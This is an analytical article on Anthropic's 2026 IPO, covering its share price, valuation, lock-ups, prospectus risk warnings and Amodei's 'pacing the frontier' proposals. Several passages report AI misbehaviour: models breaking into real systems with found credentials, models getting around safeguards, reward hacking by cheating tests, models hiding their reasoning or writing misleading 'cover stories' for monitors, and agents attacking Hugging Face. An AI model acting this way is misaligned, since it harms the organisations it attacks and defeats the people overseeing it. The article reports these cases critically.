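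The stock recovered within days. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reports that it closed above $100 for the first time on 30 November, after Amodei published an essay proposing a framework for AI regulation. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, until January. Investors didn't seem to mind. Ygal Arounian, an analyst at Wedbush, expected no material effect on revenue unless the delays grew longer.

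Anthropic's shares rose 34% in the week to 2 December. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent computing capacity to AI developers, rose 23% and 18%, so a good part of Anthropic's rebound probably came from a general recovery in AI stocks.

These swings make it hard to judge whether Anthropic sold its shares too cheaply. At the first close, buyers in the offering had a combined gain of about $16 billion, money that Anthropic could in theory have raised itself. Six days after the debut, the shares were at $81.91 and that gain was gone. By 2 December, the buyers had a gain of about $30 billion.

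### The comparison with SpaceX

| | SpaceX, June 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offering price | $135 | $83 |
| Valuation at that price | $1.77 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Amount raised | $75 billion | $81.3 billion, or $93.5 billion with the option |
| Opening trade | +11% | +34% |
| First close | +19% | +17% |

*Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives the first-day figures for SpaceX. The two companies' shares ended their first days with similar gains, but investors who bought SpaceX at the open were up about 7% by the close, while those who bought Anthropic at the open were down 13%.

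Anthropic's IPO set a record for the amount raised, but investors valued SpaceX more highly. Because Anthropic has no rocket business, its share price is a better measure than SpaceX's of what investors think an AI developer is worth. OpenAI will therefore find it harder to dismiss a comparison with Anthropic when it tries to list.

### Doubts about the price

Bloomberg reported on the day of the debut that some investors were mainly worried about slowing growth. A rough calculation shows why growth matters so much at this price. If investors will pay 25 times annual profit for a mature company, Anthropic would need $60 billion of profit to be worth $1.5 trillion. If it eventually keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, that would require $240 billion of revenue, about three times October's run-rate. Reaching that would take about three years if revenue grew 45% a year, or about five at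 25%. Even then, the shares would be worth only what buyers paid in the offering, assuming Anthropic issued no more of them.

The price competition Kahn warned about would make the target harder to reach. If Anthropic kept only 15% of its revenue as profit, it would need $400 billion of revenue to justify the same valuation. Its fixed computing contracts add to this risk.

The research firm New Constructs was far more pessimistic, saying in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, or about $8 a share on the fully diluted count. The company already held nearly that much in cash and short-term investments, so the estimate implied that the business itself was worth almost nothing. That is hard to accept for a company with $17 billion of quarterly revenue, unless one treats its computing contracts as debts it will struggle to pay.

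Others were more concerned about the timing than about the company. Callie Cox of the investment adviser Plancorp warned that popular IPOs rarely do well straight away (Dina, 2026, *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*). The venture investor Jack Selby feared that a weak offering would hurt confidence in AI companies generally.

### The optimists

Parekh, who used to work at Goldman Sachs, one of the two lead underwriters, compares the valuation with run-rate revenue. In August, the $2 trillion valuation was about 30 times run-rate revenue of $65 billion. By November, the asking price had fallen to $1.4 trillion and run-rate revenue had grown to $81 billion, so the multiple was about 17. The rally then raised it to about 24 at the 2 December price.

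The investment bank Needham began covering the stock on its first day, with a buy rating and a target of $150, which would value Anthropic at about $2.7 trillion, fully diluted. Five firms with early buy ratings, including Needham, had an average target of about $116, so the other four averaged roughly $108.

By 2 December the average price target had risen to $131. Fourteen analysts rated the stock a buy or strong buy and three a hold. Rob Oliver of Baird called Anthropic a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears" and told growth investors to buy it. He thought the market had become too gloomy about AI and expected businesses to adopt it quickly in the coming year.

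Needham, Baird and Wedbush are not among the 22 banks that Anthropic lists as underwriters, so they had no fees from this offering to protect. US rules bar analysts at underwriting banks from publishing on a new stock for at least ten days, and many banks wait 25 days, so a lot of their ratings will probably appear in mid-December. Those ratings deserve somewhat less weight because the banks chose the price and sold the shares. Other firms may also hope for work on Anthropic's next share sale. FactSet, a financial data company, had found no analyst who recommended selling.

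### When more shares can reach the market

Investors bought only about 6% of Anthropic's fully diluted shares in the public offering. In *If Anthropic Does This It Could Reach $130 By Year End*, Sirois (2026) thought the small number of tradable shares could decide whether the price recovered. With so few shares available, a small change in demand can move the price a lot.

More will arrive in stages. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company wanted to let existing holders sell some stock in the offering and was considering longer lock-ups than usual for the rest. The main steps are:

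- **18 November 2026:** certain existing stockholders sold 23.6 million shares in the offering itself.
- **19 November 2026:** staff could sell 10% of their shares from the first day of trading.
- **Later dates:** the 10 November amendment lists when more restricted stock could become eligible for resale at the earliest, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).
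- **About 17 May 2027:** 180-day lock-ups end, if they run from the day Anthropic set the price.

The chip companies can't resell their shares straight away either, because Anthropic did not register them with the SEC. Buyers of unregistered stock generally have to wait at least six months before selling it on the market.

If holders sold just a tenth of the shares that were not in the IPO or the private placement, about 1.7 billion shares would reach the market, 50% more than in the IPO. MarketWatch expects such an oversupply to hold down the share price over the next year. The founders' pledges of about 1.3 billion shares could add to it, because charities usually have to sell donated stock before they can spend the money. But investors already know about the lock-ups and pledges, so the price should already reflect some of this. Releasing shares in stages also makes a collapse on any one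 date less likely.

Bears also point to a $75 million share sale by Anthropic's chief financial officer. If he sold at the offering price, that was about 900,000 shares, too few to add meaningfully to the supply. The sale may or may not reflect doubts about the company, since executives often sell to pay taxes or diversify.

Other AI companies are competing for the same investors' money. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised almost $195 billion in less than six months, including the private placement, and OpenAI plans to list in 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the week of Anthropic's debut that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. MarketWatch, citing the Financial Times, reported that by 1 December OpenAI was struggling to complete a private funding round and had cut its target from $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, partly because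 Anthropic had sold so much stock at a lower-than-expected price.

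## Do the risk warnings mean anything?

Investors paid $83 a share even though the prospectus contained about 94 pages on how they might lose their money, including a passage on the possible end of humanity. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (Direct Message News, 2026) discusses this contrast. Commentators have read the warnings as honesty, advertising, legal caution, or a softened account of what Anthropic's own people believe. More than one of these readings can apply to the same warning. An admission that a model could help somebody build a weapon may be true, and may also protect the company from a lawsuit and make the model sound impressive.

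### Honesty that costs something

On the day of the filing, Mills called it an "unusually candid warning" about a business whose technology may become harder to control. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research attributed the candor more to the rules. He told Ortutay that a company selling shares on a US exchange has to set out its risks very clearly, and that this transparency is one of the strengths of American markets.

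The length of Anthropic's risk warnings is poor evidence of candor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) described the disclosures as unusually exhaustive, but Mills' comparison of technology prospectuses shows that other companies' risk factors are long too. Anthropic's run to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and 15,600 for Meta, which went public in 2012. Quantum computers don't pose the risk of resisting shutdown, so much of the growth since Meta's listing probably has causes other than AI risk.

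Statements that a company would rather not make are better evidence. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations' systems. In one case, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic also told investors, in a passage quoted by ABC News, that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people develop chemical or biological weapons. Both disclosures describe the past or present, and a hostile lawyer or senator could quote them for years.

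State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued in September that candor in the prospectus would be risky for Anthropic. If the company described the danger of AI as its staff do, plaintiffs and short sellers would have a signed document to use against it. But if it played the danger down, its own head of alignment science would be on record contradicting it. State of AI predicted that Anthropic would present catastrophe only as a matter of regulation, reputation and liability. This was about half right, because Anthropic did connect the danger to its business, as SEC rules require, but it also kept the language about existential risk.

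The liability rules also make it cheaper to admit a known failure than to hide it. Honesty is less impressive when it benefits the company, but investors get the same facts either way.

Before the filing appeared, Morningstar analyst Harrison Rolfes suggested that readers look for details on safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring, and whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit how Anthropic sells its best models. Anthropic gave considerable detail on incidents and governance. On the cost of safeguards, it estimated how much revenue came from customers who broke its rules, but published accounts of the S-1 mention no estimate of what it would lose by holding back a model.

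### "Doom marketing"

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics had accused Anthropic of "doom marketing" well before the S-1. The term means promoting a product as so good that it is bad. Trent (2026) makes the accusation at length in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. He writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department, "called 'existential risk'", and points to September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's misuse report and Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents came within days of each other.

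Fear could plausibly increase sales. If a bank believes that criminals will soon attack it with AI as capable as Claude, it has to buy similarly capable AI to defend itself, possibly from Anthropic. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) describes people who follow the industry reasoning that the danger makes spending on AI compulsory rather than optional. One of them said this kind of attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow".

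But the answer depends on the warning. The table sorts some of the S-1's disclosures by whether Anthropic states them as fact and whether they would plausibly help a salesperson.

| What Anthropic told investors | Fact or possibility | Would it help sell Claude? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI could threaten humanity | Possibility | Perhaps, by suggesting great power |
| Its best models could help weapons makers | Fact about ability | Perhaps, for the same reason |
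| Models broke into real systems during tests | Fact | It shows skill, but also recklessness |
| People or models have gotten around its safeguards | Fact | No |
| Models have become better at concealing their behavior | Fact | No |
| Rule-breakers supplied 5% to 7% of revenue | Estimate | No |

Most of the warnings in the table are bad advertising. A bank that might let Claude make payments doesn't want to learn that such models sometimes hide what they are doing. The sentence about humanity is also too heavily qualified for a company seeking attention. Anthropic made its grandest claims in the founders' letter, where it was free to boast. It also has better ways to show what its models can do. In November, one of its mathematicians used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

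State of AI adds that no underwriter wants a client's head of alignment science to announce, weeks before a road show, that the company has no plan for its most serious problem. That is a good argument against the theory that Anthropic staged the September controversy, but a weaker answer to Trent's larger complaint, because a company can believe in a danger and still profit from talking about it.

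Amodei (2026) replies to the charge in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that Anthropic has kept informing the public about the risks and arguing for regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". The accusations may well have been unpleasant, but persisting despite them doesn't settle whether the warnings are marketing, since a company would also persist with marketing that worked.

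City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the British politician Darren Jones wrote to the UN secretary-general and others that opinions ranged from fear of the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype" before share sales, and that governments had to step in either way. Investors have more reason to care which view is right, because a company that exaggerates its product's power is worth less than one that doesn't.

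### When "could" is misleading

The least flattering explanation is that Anthropic included the warnings only to prevent lawsuits. A risk factor describes what might happen without committing the company to any action. If Anthropic warns that its safety measures may fall behind its models, and the measures do fall behind, it hasn't broken a commitment.

This correctly describes what binds Anthropic. But a warning can still expose a company to lawsuits if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has let shareholders sue over such warnings, and its territory includes San Francisco, where Anthropic is based.

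One of those cases concerned Alphabet, Google's parent. In early 2018 Google found that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed private data to outside developers. According to the shareholders, staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would bring regulators' attention. Alphabet's risk factors already warned that this kind of exposure could happen, and it then told investors in two quarterly reports that they had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the shareholders had a case, because describing a risk only as something that could happen can mislead a reasonable investor when it already has. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

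Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that improper access to users' data could harm its business. Shareholders said it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused such data. Facebook replied that its business had not yet suffered, so the harm it had warned about was still hypothetical. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected that defense over a dissent, because the improper access had already happened, whether or not it had harmed the business. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without ruling on the question.

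These rulings came early in each lawsuit, when judges assume that the shareholders' version of events is true, so neither court found that the company had misled anyone. Other courts may disagree with them. In a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit treated risk factors as statements about the future that don't tell investors what is happening now. But Anthropic is more exposed in one way. The Alphabet and Facebook shareholders sued under a law that requires proof of intent or recklessness, which a buyer who sues Anthropic over its prospectus would not need.

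The rulings suggest asking of any warning whether the company described the event only as a possibility, whether it had already happened, and whether a reasonable investor would have cared. In its October S-1, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its own AI development "until after it has occurred". On 2 November it added that this had happened before.

So in the October text, Anthropic described something as a possibility when it had already happened at the company. An investor would probably have cared, because the speed of that research is central to the company's plans and safety rules. If the sentence had stayed unchanged, it would have been a reasonable target for a lawsuit. But only the final text counts, and Anthropic corrected the sentence about two weeks before it priced the shares. The SEC's comment letters may show whether its staff asked for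 the change.

Anthropic's lawyers seem to have written other passages with this danger in mind. They say the company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", which covers both the past and the future. The general warning Nolan describes, about surveillance states, is weaker because it leaves out the cases of government-linked spying with Claude that Anthropic already knew about. A lawsuit over this would probably fail because Anthropic had published those cases itself six weeks earlier, whereas Google had kept its fault quiet.

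This makes it hard to tell how much of the warnings is candor and how much is legal caution. Anthropic may have used the past tense as much because of Ninth Circuit rulings as out of honesty.

### Less than Anthropic's people believe

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger from AI "quite a lot" in its S-1 and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, because it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He also thinks it played down its willingness to pay for safety. If he is right on both counts, shareholders face more danger than the S-1 suggests, and also a greater chance that the company will give up profit to reduce it.

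The Council on Foreign Relations published a similar criticism of an earlier Anthropic report about self-improving AI. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the company "absolutely right to issue a warning" but argues that it understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them.

The best evidence that the S-1 understates the risks is that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, gave a stronger warning in September. State of AI notes that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and was worried about future systems that could improve themselves, a qualification most headlines dropped. The S-1's warning also concerns more advanced systems, so it differs from Hubinger's less than the headlines suggested.

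Anthropic told investors that people "within our organization" had raised concerns about extinction. That is still weaker than the view of a senior scientist there who thinks the danger is greater than one in ten, because the same wording would apply if the concern came from an intern. Anthropic could have accurately said that some of the people responsible for alignment considered the danger substantial, without adopting anyone's estimate of the probability.

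Leaving out the number was fair, since other serious researchers put the probability near zero. So Mowshowitz's complaint is stronger on tone and emphasis than on missing facts.

### Buyers who weren't frightened

Investors didn't treat the warnings as a reason to stay away. People who believed every word might still have bought, so the buying doesn't show that investors thought the warnings were empty.

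An investor who fears extinction gains nothing by choosing a company in another industry, because extinction would wipe out that investment too. Her choice matters only in the futures where she survives to spend the money, and those may be the futures in which a successful AI company does best.

An investor who believes the warnings should care more about dangers that would leave the economy intact, such as a forced delay or a ban. Anthropic's shares rose after Amodei disclosed a training delay on 30 November, but this is weak evidence of how investors view such dangers, because AI stocks were recovering generally. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter, or welcomed it as a sign of care. One person told Axios that investors were "all over the map", which is probably the safest description.

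Like Chakravorti, Direct Message News is concerned about people who own no shares. Investors can choose whether to take the risk for a possible profit, but "Nobody can buy out of the downside," it says. The stock market's reaction therefore can't show whether the public should be satisfied with the warnings.

### "Pacing the frontier"

Since nothing in a risk factor obliges Anthropic to sacrifice revenue, what it does when safety is expensive is more informative. Amodei set out the company's position in his September essay. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had also alarmed him. Developers should therefore slow the rate at which they make models more capable, without halting training. The plan has three steps:

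1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

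Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. Antitrust law is an obvious obstacle, since competitors that agree to release better products more slowly may look like a cartel.

He also answered an old objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He thinks that was true in 2023, when models were too weak to misbehave in instructive ways. Today's models can deceive and attack, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

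The case for acting together is reasonable, because if Anthropic slowed down alone, its rivals could catch up and create the same danger a few months later. But the position is also convenient for whoever is ahead. If Anthropic leads a competitor by three months and every developer then works at half speed, the competitor needs six months to reach where Anthropic is now, so the lead doubles in calendar time. This is presumably what Trent means when he writes that the word "frontier" works like a moat.

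Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse, and accepts that Amodei's concern may be sincere. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. He says people should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". However, a slowdown would not benefit Anthropic in every way, because the company needs rapid growth to pay its computing bills.

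Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published twelve days after the IPO priced. He proposed a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He said Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators and had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models.

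Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At October's run-rate, Anthropic takes in about $9.3 billion in six weeks. If the new model would have raised sales by a fifth, a six-week delay in its release would cost the company about $1.9 billion in revenue, a real sacrifice but one that a company of this size can afford.

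The 14-day wait delays Anthropic much less. The company can keep using its older models in the meantime, so it loses only the extra progress the new model would have added. If the new model would speed up research by 20%, a two-week wait loses about three days' progress. Amodei presented the wait as an experiment and a small first step.

Some of his policy positions could cost Anthropic more. He wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability for harm, and that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. A company that can't fully insure itself against harm from its own models has a strong financial reason to ask for the opposite. But an earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked, would have restricted state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it would have overridden so many of them that it was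 not clearly better than passing nothing.

Amodei cites the company's record, saying Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. Anthropic's theory is that good safety practices spread to other companies. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this method but doubts the strategy, because Anthropic influences its rivals by staying ahead of them, which also pushes them to build superintelligence faster. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, and finds that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

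These acts are better evidence of sincerity than anything in the risk factors, but they give shareholders and the public little to enforce. Amodei hopes to formalize the steps "over time", and until then Anthropic can change them.

### What employees fear

Six days before that essay, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all.

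The sources described two technical problems. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning those rewards by cheating, including by bypassing safety barriers. The second is that researchers used to catch bad behavior by reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced internal models now sometimes leave that reasoning out or write a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it.

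Two dozen anonymous sources can't establish what most employees think. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, worried people are more likely to call a reporter, and some of the sources worked at neither company. Insiders also disagreed, and some thought the problems could be fixed. But the account is consistent with Anthropic's warnings that its models are getting better at evading oversight, and it gives some support to Mowshowitz's charge of understatement. Investors could reasonably ask whether the company already doubted by 18 November that it could sell its best models. If it did, a warning that safety measures *may* fall behind would start to resemble Facebook's.

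Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. That is a better answer than a promise not to release models, because Anthropic uses its models for so much of its own work.

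The spokesperson added that Anthropic "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to the delay in pretraining. The word "may" is no more binding here than in a risk factor. Amodei has said that Anthropic will postpone the training again if it needs to, so its decision in January, when it will have public shareholders, will be stronger evidence than the promise.
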